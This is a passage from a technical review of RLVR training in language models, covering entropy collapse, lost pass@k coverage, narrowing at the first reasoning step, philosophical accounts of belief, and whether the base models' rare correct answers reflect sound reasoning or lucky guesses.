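The same reasoning applies to the choice of each token, and researchers have used it to explain entropy collapse. Cui and colleagues, building on an earlier derivation by Liu, show that when a training step changes the scores z of the possible tokens a at some position by small amounts Δz, the entropy there changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

Here Cov is the covariance, with each token weighted by its probability. It is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy falls when training raises the scores of already probable tokens the most, and rises when training raises the scores of improbable tokens or lowers those of probable ones.

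In the three-option example, the wrong option is the most probable at the start. The first step lowers its score, so the covariance is negative and the rule predicts that entropy will rise by 0.08 (the exact rise is 0.06). Later, when A has probability 0.80 and B and the wrong option have 0.10 each, a step of the same size raises the score of A, which is already the most probable option. The rule then predicts that entropy will fall by 0.040 (the exact fall is 0.039). Rewarding correct answers can therefore spread out a model's output on problems it mostly gets wrong, then narrow it once the model mostly gets them right.

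On average, though, a pretrained model's more probable responses are more often correct, so the covariance tends to be positive from the start. Cui and colleagues tracked it while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as one choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. It was largest early in training, when entropy fell fastest.

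They also trained 11 base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and found that most of the change came early. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Accuracy R and token-level entropy H followed a simple curve,

R = −a exp(H) + b

with a and b fitted separately for each model and dataset. According to this curve, a given fall in entropy comes with a smaller gain in accuracy the lower the entropy already is, and accuracy can't exceed b − a, its value at zero entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

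The fit describes runs in which nobody tried to control entropy, and Cui and colleagues caution that it may not be universal. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an added term that kept its entropy near the starting level. Single-run accuracy averaged 45.4% over five mathematics benchmarks with entropy at 0.31, compared with 45.0% under ordinary GRPO with entropy at 0.018. Accuracy can therefore rise without the fall in entropy that accompanies it in ordinary runs.

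#### Two tests of the rule

Yu and colleagues tested the covariance rule on their two Qwen2.5 models. They excluded one of the twelve training runs, in which accuracy had collapsed from 60.8% to 0.2%, and compared successive checkpoints of the other eleven. The rule correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases, and its predictions of the size of the change had a median error of 12.7%.

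This test supports the whole explanation less than it seems to. Yu and colleagues put the measured changes in token scores into the formula, which is a first-order approximation and must hold for small enough changes. The test therefore mainly shows that the changes between checkpoints were small enough. It doesn't show whether the rewards caused those changes in the way the theory supposes.

That requires replacing the score changes with the advantages computed during training. When Jin and colleagues did this, the covariance was only weakly correlated with the step-to-step change in entropy. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and their runs used AdamW. Cui and colleagues had seen the two curves move together, but they compared the curves' overall shapes, and two quantities that both start high and decline will look alike even if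 their step-to-step changes are unrelated.

#### Positive advantages and clipping

Jin and colleagues found more direct evidence that rewards drive the narrowing by changing which tokens they trained on. Token-level entropy was 0.015 when they updated the model only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and 0.88 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. Raising a sampled token's score takes probability from all the others, and the sampled token is usually already probable. Lowering its score returns probability to the alternatives.

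Clipping, which GRPO borrows from PPO, adds to the effect by limiting how much a token's probability can change in each update. With the usual limit of 20%, a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, while one of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit on increases from 20% to 28%, entropy was 0.54 instead of 0.018. But when they removed the limits in both directions, entropy still fell to 0.07, so clipping can't be the main cause.

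These figures measure token-level entropy, which rose in ProRL-1.5B even as its final answers became more alike. The covariance rule therefore explains entropy collapse better than it explains agreement between answers.

### Training on problems the model already solves

The success rate doesn't fall in any of the single-problem calculations so far. Even when path B becomes less likely, the total probability of a correct answer rises. Lost coverage therefore needs a further explanation. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one based on which problems the updates come from.

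Yuan and colleagues start from the pass@k formula. If a model solves a problem with probability p, pass@k rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1), which for large k is close to zero unless p is very small. Suppose the model gets one of its eight training attempts at a problem right. Taking p to be 1/8, pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on this problem can raise pass@1 but can barely change pass@256. Yuan and colleagues describe such updates as overtraining with respect to pass@256, and they calculate that most updates in a standard run fit this description, even in the first pass through the data.

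However, a single success in eight runs is weak evidence about p. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% will produce at least one correct run in about 1.6% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only about 40%. Reinforcing that correct run would improve coverage considerably. Yuan and colleagues allow for uncertainty about p by treating all success rates as equally likely beforehand, and still find that 97% of the possible benefit to pass@256 comes from problems with no successes. That assumption is optimistic for hard problem sets, where very low success rates are common.

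They tested the argument by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on about 7,500 problems from MATH. By the end, the share of problems with seven or eight correct runs out of eight had risen from 16.0% to 64.3%. After epoch 5, accuracy on the training problems went on rising from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed at around 72%. The averages for two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, show what the last 15 epochs did:

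| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Three quarters of the training raised single-run accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. Yue and colleagues' checkpoints show a similar pattern.

Saturation explains why the later updates didn't improve coverage, but not why they reduced it. More practice on a problem that the model solves 80% of the time won't reduce that problem's pass@256. The losses were on other problems, so the sharpening must have spread through the parameters that all prompts share. A problem the model never solves has an exact gradient of zero, so any narrowing there must come from training on other problems. Jin and colleagues found some spreading of this kind when they measured entropy on the prompts themselves. During mathematical training, this entropy fell even for prompts from other fields, although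 less than for mathematical ones.

Yuan and colleagues tested this more directly by restricting updates to problems with a given number of successes in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, while training only on those with one, four or eight successes tended to lower it, with larger losses at higher counts. This is good evidence that training on solved problems reduces coverage of other problems, but the groups also differ in the kinds of update they allow. When all eight attempts fail, the only available update is to make those outputs less probable, and Jin and colleagues' results suggest that such updates preserve entropy whatever problems they come from.

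Under GRPO, a group with eight correct runs drops out of the update, so these experiments needed a different scheme, which gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In the same study, GRPO also lowered pass@256 on MATH500, from 96.2% to 93.0%, compared with 92.0% for a plain policy gradient with the +1 and −1 rewards. Yuan and colleagues used a single training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether larger models overtrain as quickly. They also report that the trained models solved some problems the base model never had, but failed on a larger number that the base model had solved.

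### Narrowing at the first reasoning step

A model might lose a method because it stops trying it, or because it still tries it but can no longer finish. These are hard to tell apart by repeated sampling alone, because a method that never appears in the samples can't be examined. Zhou and Li avoided this problem by using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers, each used once, to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they knew which ones a model had missed.

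They grouped the solutions by their first number and operator, which they call the entrance. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, the entrance "4 ×" includes solutions that begin with 4 × 7 and solutions that begin with 4 × 9. The probability of solving the puzzle through a given entrance is the probability of choosing that entrance times the probability of finishing correctly from there.

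Zhou and Li followed two models with 3 billion parameters. They trained one with PPO themselves, and the other was a published model that others had trained with GRPO. The early and late checkpoints in the table are from steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run and steps 25 and 450 of the GRPO run.

| Measure | PPO: early | PPO: late | GRPO: early | GRPO: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.051 | 0.285 | 0.121 | 0.429 |
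| Pass@256 | 0.596 | 0.385 | 0.750 | 0.621 |
| Share of all valid solutions found in 320 runs | 0.337 | 0.111 | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Completion rate from a supplied entrance | 0.113 | 0.212 | 0.131 | 0.188 |

Both models became more accurate but found fewer of the valid solutions. Only part of this drop came from problems the model could no longer solve at all. On the 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both checkpoints, the share of valid solutions it found still fell from 0.564 to 0.286.

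For the last row, Zhou and Li began the model's response with a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *" and counted how often the model completed a valid solution through that entrance. This rate went up in both models. For 28 entrances that the PPO model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 runs at step 275, the completion rate was 0.475 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.529 at the later one, a difference well within chance. The later model could still finish these solutions about half the time when they were started for it, even though it no longer started them itself.

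They also measured the probability each model assigned to a set of valid solutions written by the program. In the PPO run, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 before the first operator and by only 0.28 after it. A fall of 4.50 makes a token about 90 times less probable. For the GRPO model, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71. Some of this may reflect the program's wording, since a model trained to begin in its own style will assign a low probability to any other opening. But the largest single fall was on the first number, where the choice between solutions begins.

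The policy gradient offers a reason for this pattern. The entrances' probabilities sum to one, so raising one leaves less for the others. By Zhou and Li's formula, a gradient step changes an entrance's score in proportion to q(μ − μ̄), where q is the probability of choosing it, μ is its success rate and μ̄ is the average success rate over all entrances. If the average is 80%, the score of an entrance that leads to a correct solution half the time will fall. The arithmetic after the entrance is much the same whichever one the model takes, so training on one entrance also improves the arithmetic that follows the others.

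The first step is unusually important in Countdown because only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation follow it. In ordinary mathematics problems, hundreds of tokens follow the first step, and no program can list the solutions, so Zhou and Li used the first complete calculation in a response as a stand-in for the entrance. They compared the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with their SimpleRL-Zoo versions on six benchmarks. After RLVR, the entropy of the first calculation was 30% lower in the smaller model and 41% lower in the larger one, while pass@64 hardly changed. On a GSM8K question about how many cookies someone baked last year, given this year's total, the 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from the total in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained model never worked backwards in 64 responses, 53 of which used the same algebraic equation.

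Zhou and Li then gave the trained model first calculations that only the base model had used. From there, it reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500, so it could still use most of these routes. In longer solutions, the model also sometimes fails to finish a route after starting it.

This early narrowing doesn't always occur with RLVR. OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, went through RLVR after training first on worked solutions and then on pairs of better and worse responses. During RLVR, its single-run accuracy rose from 50.8% to 61.3%, while the entropy of the first calculation fell by only about 10%, from 1.27 to 1.14.

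## Three readings of why the answers agree more

Most researchers in the pass@k dispute are arguing about ability. Wu and colleagues ask whether RLVR expands a model's reasoning capabilities or reinforces patterns it already has, and Yue and colleagues ask much the same. Neither argument depends on whether the trained model believes its answers more firmly, so any conclusion about belief is a further inference. The results allow at least three readings. The first is that the trained model holds firmer views about the answers. The second is that its sampling has concentrated on fewer outputs, without any added support for the answer they reach. The third is that there is no general choice to make between the first two, either because the facts differ from question to question or because a model's view is just its distribution of answers.

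### What it would take to hold a view

Philosophers disagree about what belief is. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats it as a pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so when asked, look there when they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if they find none. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them a person has, and the more central those are, the more accurate it is to say they believe it. In many in-between cases, neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" is quite right.

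The main rival to dispositionalism is representationalism. Schwitzgebel describes it in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* as the view that a person believes something when a representation with the right content plays the right causal role in their thinking. Moore and Botterill (2023) argue against his dispositionalist account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. Both sides can accept that belief normally shows itself in more than one way, and giving the same answer whenever the same question is repeated is only one disposition among many. For example, a student who always answers 408 to 17 × 24 but gives a different number for 24 × 17 doesn't have a settled view about the product.

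Schwitzgebel also allows excuses for not acting on a belief. If Joe keeps quiet about his beer only because speaking would set off a bomb, he still believes that it is there. Similarly, a run that reaches the length limit before giving an answer needn't count against the model's having a view, though a finished run with a different answer does.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria specifically for language models. The criteria apply to a representation inside the model, which researchers usually try to read with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states.

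- Accuracy: the representation should be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should obey logic or the rules of probability, at least roughly, and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

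Rephrasing statements can make probes less accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of probes that had identified true statements with high accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

They examine the model's internals because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. The main studies of agreement after RLVR, however, compare sampled answers, so the criteria apply to them only by analogy. Coherence is the easiest to apply, because a model with a view should give the same answer to equivalent questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, similarly counts a belief as robustly held when a model answers several related questions consistently. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often.

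Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give a reason to measure stability separately from probability. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but its belief about Oslo is more fragile if it also regards "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. To measure this, they paired each statement a model believed with every other statement it didn't reject. They then used a probe to estimate whether the model would still believe the first statement given the second. The first statement's stability was the share of pairs in which the probe estimated that it would.

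Dies and colleagues found that, across 12 models and three subjects, a belief's probability typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Among beliefs of equal probability, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenges in conversation in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. These results make it plausible that two answers with the same agreement rate could differ in firmness, but they don't prove it, because the probabilities came from probes and the study did not compare models before and after RLVR.

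Together, these works suggest a way to test whether a trained model holds a firmer view on a question than its base model did. Its view is firmer if its answer survives more changes: a new wording, a different line of reasoning, or a user who insists without argument that the answer is wrong. The model should also rely on the answer in follow-up questions. Agreement between repeated runs is a sign of a firm view but can't establish one. The answer needn't be correct, since people hold firm false views, and a good counterargument may still change it.

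### The case for a firmer view

A child who is guessing at a multiplication problem usually gives different answers on different tries, but gives the same one after learning it. Models often change in this way after RLVR. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1, for an agreement rate of 0.16. If training raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.8 and leaves the rest spread evenly over the same seven errors, the agreement rate rises to 0.65, and nearly all of that agreement is on the correct answer.

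Another argument rests on entropy figures from Wu and colleagues. In ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B, uncertainty about the next token rose while the final answers became more alike. On AMC 2023, DAPO-32B's token-level entropy rose from 0.16 to 0.19 while its answer-level entropy fell from 1.32 to 0.09. If less certain token choices mean that the runs reason in more varied ways, then more varied reasoning now leads to the same answer. People treat this kind of convergence as a sign of knowledge. Someone who adds a column of figures from the top and then from the bottom, and gets the same total, has better reason to trust it than someone who adds from the top twice. This argument is an inference from the data, and Wu and colleagues read the same figures the other way, as "local stochasticity without global exploration".

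The argument is flawed because token-level entropy doesn't measure how different the routes are. A model could choose evenly between two entirely different routes with its first token and then write 999 more tokens without any uncertainty. Its average token-level entropy would be about 0.0007. Another model could follow the same route in every run but choose evenly between two synonyms at every tenth token. Its average would be about 0.07, a hundred times higher.

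The per-token average also ignores response length. The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the entropies at its positions, so a shorter response can vary less overall even when each token is less certain. Multiplying Wu and colleagues' average entropies by their average response lengths gives a rough total. This total fell by about a quarter for ProRL-1.5B, whose responses became much shorter, and rose more than fivefold for DAPO-32B. The many-routes argument is therefore weaker for ProRL than it appears from the per-token figures. Even for DAPO-32B, the total includes differences in wording as well as method.

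Wu and colleagues also measured how well ProRL and its base model predict solutions written by other models, using perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability per token. For solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 to AIME 2024 problems, perplexity rose from 8.76 for the base model to 14.91 for ProRL on problems that neither model solved, and from 1.70 to 2.12 on those that only the base model solved. ProRL therefore gives less probability to other ways of writing a solution. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference is formatting, but the result doesn't suggest that training made more solution methods available. A direct test would sort the models' solutions by method. Yu and colleagues did this for two smaller Qwen models and found that the variety of correct methods fell slightly or moderately.

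The firmer-view reading could still be right without the many-routes argument, because a person can hold a firm and well-founded view while knowing only one way to reach it. But the main remaining evidence for it is the change from scattered errors to one answer, and other processes can produce agreement too.

### The case for concentrated sampling

One such process, lowering the sampling temperature, requires no training. Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, giving a wrong answer with probability 0.40, the correct one with 0.35 and another wrong one with 0.25. Its agreement rate is 0.345 at temperature 1 and 0.66 at temperature 0.1. At temperature zero, the model gives the most probable answer every time, apart from occasional rounding effects, so the rate is 1 or very nearly 1. Nothing the model has learned has changed, and the answer its runs now agree on is wrong. Agreement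 alone therefore can't show that a model has a view, let alone a firmer one.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, make a closely related argument about credences, or degrees of belief. Researchers often estimate a model's credence from how consistently it answers. If it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 runs, they infer that it is about 95% confident. But that percentage depends on the temperature the user chose, whereas any credence the model has should depend on what it learned. A low top-p value can also nearly guarantee consistent answers.

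Studies of RLVR compare two models at the same sampling settings, so one could reply that the added agreement must come from what training changed. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off is the natural choice, because it leaves the learned probabilities as they are. But they say that even then, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should reliably track the model's confidence in it.

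Fixing the settings doesn't remove the problem entirely, because training can have the same effect as a lower temperature. Halving the temperature gives the same probabilities as doubling all the token scores. If training only doubled a model's scores, its answers at temperature 1 would agree more than the base model's, but it would have no better grounds for them. Training probably causes some concentration of this kind, because policy-gradient updates favour outputs that are already common.

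RLVR evidently does more than act like a lower temperature. In the example above, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of the most common answer, which is wrong, from 0.40 to 0.79, but it can't make the correct answer the most common one. RLVR rewards only correct answers, and the trained models do become more accurate. A lower temperature also doesn't readily explain the ProRL and DAPO-32B results, because it reduces uncertainty about the next token at any given position. Since a lower temperature can increase agreement too, agreement alone isn't enough evidence that a model holds a view, but some of the agreement RLVR adds may still reflect one.

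This reading is also inferred from work on ability. *DeepSeekMath* comes closest to stating it, concluding that reinforcement learning made a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. That conclusion doesn't rule out that the model's views became firmer, since a person who goes from sometimes finding the right answer to always finding it may have gained a firm view without any new ability.

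### No single answer, or nothing further to find

A more modest form of the third reading is that the explanation differs from question to question. A trained model might have a firm belief about an arithmetic problem that it can solve in several wordings, but merely repeat the first plausible approach on an olympiad problem. Benchmark averages would then mix the two cases. Dies and colleagues found differences of this sort between subjects. In the median model, beliefs about the locations of cities had an average stability of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs and other treatments. The models also tended to have unusually fragile beliefs about the same statements, although the statements themselves or the shared measurement method could explain some of that overlap.

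The more radical form holds that a view is just the distribution of answers. If that means the distribution for a single prompt, then higher agreement is a firmer view, and the first two readings differ only in words. A problem is that anyone could then make a model's views firmer by turning down the temperature. A defender could fix the temperature at 1, but would still have to count the model's views about 17 × 24 and 24 × 17 as separate.

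A more plausible version considers the model's answers to many different prompts. It resembles interpretationism, the position that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* defends a related position, that actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience determine all the facts about belief. Keeling and Street, by contrast, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean that the models have real internal states that help to explain their behaviour.

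*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested the interpretationist idea on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment would go. For every case, models answered 16 prompts, which asked for a probability, a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder used a model's answers to some of the prompts to infer a single number, its supposed degree of belief, and then tried to predict its other answers from that number. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models were less predictable, and often decided differently when the same choice was presented as a bet.

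So some models do show the consistency that holding a view requires, at least on questions like these. This doesn't show that RLVR produces that consistency, since the models differed in size, data and much else. The 2024 philosophy paper *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* had found the evidence on whether language models have robust dispositions to act inconclusive.

In their last experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, begin reasoning about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each beginning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between these beginnings. A model may therefore form its view partly while reasoning in a particular run. In that case, agreement between runs would be more like agreement between several people than like one person's confidence. RLVR could make the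 runs agree more without making the view reached in any one of them more resistant to challenge.

In this version of the third reading, a view is a pattern across many prompts, so whether RLVR has made it firmer is still an empirical question. It depends on how the answers change when the prompt changes. The question is settled by definition only in the single-prompt version.

### What each reading predicts

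The predictions below are inferences from the readings, and some results would fit more than one reading. For example, a firm false view and concentrated sampling can both produce agreement on a wrong answer, and telling them apart would require rewording the question or challenging the answer. The last column uses the single-prompt version of the distribution view, in which agreement and firmness are the same thing, so its entries mostly describe possible results.

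| Point | Firmer view | Concentrated sampling | Depends on the question | Nothing beyond the answer distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost solutions | Mostly lucky guesses or unsound reasoning | Sound solutions too | Sound solutions, but only on some problems | Less support for the lost answers, however the model had reached them |
| Agreement on wrong answers | Rises little, except where the model has a consistent misconception | Rises widely, as common errors become more common | Rises on some kinds of problem | Any rise is a firmer false view |
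| Calibration | Accuracy keeps pace with agreement | Agreement rises more than accuracy | Good on some kinds of problem, poor on others | Measures how accurate the views are, whatever their firmness |
| Stability under changed wording or challenge | Better than in the base model | No better than in the base model | Better on some questions only | A new prompt has its own distribution, and so its own view |
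| Restoring spread at equal accuracy | Methods vary more, but the answers stay as stable | Answers vary more, with no loss of stability under rewording or challenge | Answers become less stable on some questions only | More varied answers are a weaker view |

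## Are the lost solutions real reasoning or lucky guesses?

A run can reach the right final answer by accident. If the base model's extra successes at high k are mostly lucky guesses, little is lost when training removes them, and the trained model looks more like one with a firmer view. If they come from sound reasoning, training has made some usable solutions too rare to find. Pass@k doesn't distinguish these cases. For example, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) subtracts the base model's pass@256 from the trained model's and interprets a negative result as a shrunken set of reachable problems, regardless of how the runs reached their answers.

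### How far guessing alone can go

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who picked a number from that range at random, without reading the problem, would be right once in 1,000 tries on average. The chance of at least one hit in 1,024 tries is

1 − (999/1000)^1024 ≈ 0.64

At that rate, the random guesser would solve about 19 of 30 problems on average. Yue and colleagues' base model solved 23 of the AIME 2024 problems and its trained version solved 19, so these totals alone are weak evidence of reasoning. With 8,192 tries, the random guesser would reach 99.97%, above the 93.3% Wu and colleagues measured for ProRL's base model.

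Real models evidently don't guess like this. Many of their wrong runs end in an answer that the model worked out, and the same wrong answers keep coming back. If only a tenth of the runs were random guesses, the chance of at least one correct guess in 1,024 runs would fall to about 10%. But a model can also narrow the answer down to 100 plausible numbers, and if it guessed among them in all 1,024 runs, it would almost certainly be right at least once. The number of correct answers is more informative than whether there was one, since random guessing produces five or more in 1,024 tries only about 0.4% of the time.

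Guessing is easier still when there are fewer possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested an already fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on probability problems with only 30 different answers in the test set. The model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 runs. They propose a stricter measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the runs are correct. On five kinds of problem that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% of problems in at least 20% of runs, compared with 22.7% after GRPO. When at least 80% of runs had to be correct, the shares were 1.1% and 12.0%.

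Cover@τ measures how reliably a model solves problems, but not whether its rare correct answers came from sound reasoning. With a threshold of 20%, it doesn't count a problem solved in only 1 of 100 runs, whether the solution was a valid proof or a lucky guess.

### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real reasoning from lucky guesses directly in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, counts a run as a success only if both its final answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compute it with the usual pass@k estimator, replacing the number of correct answers with the number of runs that meet both conditions.

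Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, which had only been pretrained, with DAPO-32B. Reading every solution by hand was impractical, so they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. They gave it each problem and solution and asked it to identify any calculation errors, logical errors, misunderstood concepts or missing steps, even if the final answer was right, and then to answer yes or no on whether the solution was correct. The judge assessed each solution three times, and they calculated the results under three rules, which counted a solution as correct if it received at least one yes, a majority or all three.

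One of their examples is an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every such rhombus. In one run, the base model wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square. Correct algebra from that assumption would have given 960, but the model also misplaced a corner, which halved the result to 480, the right answer.

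The base model caught up with the trained one on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in ordinary pass@k, as in earlier studies, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on both in CoT-pass@k at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model may have seen some of the older problems. If so, some of its correct answers could come from memory rather than from sound reasoning or luck.

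The result didn't hold everywhere. On MATH500 and AMC 2023 the difference was much smaller, because the base model could solve most of the problems soundly with enough tries. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement even by CoT-pass@k. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and test, because DAPO-32B trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers. But Yue and colleagues had found a 9-point lead for a base model of this size on Minerva, one of the largest reported, so the lucky-guess explanation has little support there. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and its distilled base model also showed no clear gap at large k on either AIME set.

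#### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also offer an explanation of how a reward for answers alone could favour sound reasoning. It assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. For example, if 10% of runs on a problem are sound, and sound runs are right 90% of the time while unsound ones are right 5% of the time, the overall success rate is 13.5%. Under GRPO, with a large group of runs, the average advantage is then +2.24 for sound runs and −0.25 for unsound ones, so training shifts probability towards sound reasoning.

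However, an unsound run that happens to reach the right answer gets the same +2.53 advantage as a sound one, so training also reinforces some bad reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model learned to answer many training problems correctly nearly every time. Yet on the median of these problems, the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct runs. Once every run in a group is right, GRPO has no signal to remove the other 30%.

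*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that RLVR's effect on reasoning can vary between models. In a 7-billion-parameter model, RLVR reduced the share of responses with derivation errors from 85% to 47.5%, as judged by another model. A 3-billion-parameter version mostly stopped writing out its reasoning. The judge found no reasoning in 96% of its responses, up from 27.5% before training.

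#### How far to trust the judge

*Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) cautions that using a model to judge reasoning, though common, needs care. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same solution. Asking the judge three times helps only with errors that vary between attempts, because a type of mistake it never notices would pass every time. If it instead accepted unsound solutions at random 5% of the time, only one in 8,000 unsound solutions would pass all three checks.

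The judge's errors could favour either model. Under the prompt, missing steps counted as a fault, and the base model writes much shorter solutions (about 1,400 tokens on average, compared with 5,000 for DAPO-32B, in Wu and colleagues' tests), so the judge may have rejected some that were brief but sound. Wen and colleagues also concede that the trained model may simply have learned to write reasoning in which this judge can't find an error. They read cases in which a few runs had the right answer but none passed the judge, and they agreed with the rejections. That check is better at catching sound solutions the judge rejected than flawed ones it accepted.

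They also tested the solutions without a judge, by training new copies of the base model on solutions sampled at different stages of RLVR. Copies trained on later solutions did better on AIME, and the copy trained on the final model's solutions nearly matched that model's single-run accuracy. This is good evidence that the typical solution improved, but we can learn little from it about the rare solutions that disappeared.

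### Reading the solutions by hand

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the runs that reached the right answer on the hardest problems each model could solve, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. The table shows how many of these problems had at least one run with sound reasoning.

| Problem set | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
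| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For AIME, they first removed problems that seemed easy to guess. They had the base model answer each problem many times without reasoning, and dropped any that it got right occasionally but less than about 5% of the time. This left 18 of the 30 problems, on which the pass@k curves looked much the same as before. The base model had solved a seventh hard problem in this subset, but its reasoning skipped steps and they couldn't classify it.

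For *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) also read a random sample of outputs. They report that valid reasoning supported most of the correct answers, but they don't give counts.

These checks make it unlikely that the base model's rare successes are all luck, but the AIME sample is tiny. Five out of six is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and more than 99%. The checks also covered the problems each model found hard, which aren't the same as the problems that only the base model solved. There were only four of those on AIME 2024, and the counts don't show how many of the four had a sound solution.

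Readers can also disagree about what counts as sound. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One answers a question about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items, and it makes two addition errors in its final calculation. It uses 1,924 as the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900, which is 2,024, and 805 as the sum of 437 and 468, which is 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts, so it still reaches the correct answer, 73. The method is right, so a lenient reader would accept the solution, but Wen and colleagues' judge had instructions to look for calculation errors. The other solution, about filling a grid with digits, is sound.

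Differences in strictness and in the choice of models could each explain part of the disagreement between the two groups. Yue and colleagues' AIME check used a model with 7 billion parameters, while Wen and colleagues' used one with 32 billion and a different training recipe.

Programming problems avoid much of the trouble with lucky guesses, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests and a guess rarely will. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing for code as for mathematics, so lucky answers can't explain all the lost coverage. Wen and colleagues agree that pass@k is reliable for code, but they got the opposite result with other models. AceReason-7B stayed ahead of its base model on most versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 runs, and so did Skywork-OR1-7B on the one version they describe for it. Both had started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whereas Yue and colleagues'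 7-billion-parameter model had not. The code results suggest that RLVR can make a model lose real solutions, but doesn't always.

### Whether training also adds solutions

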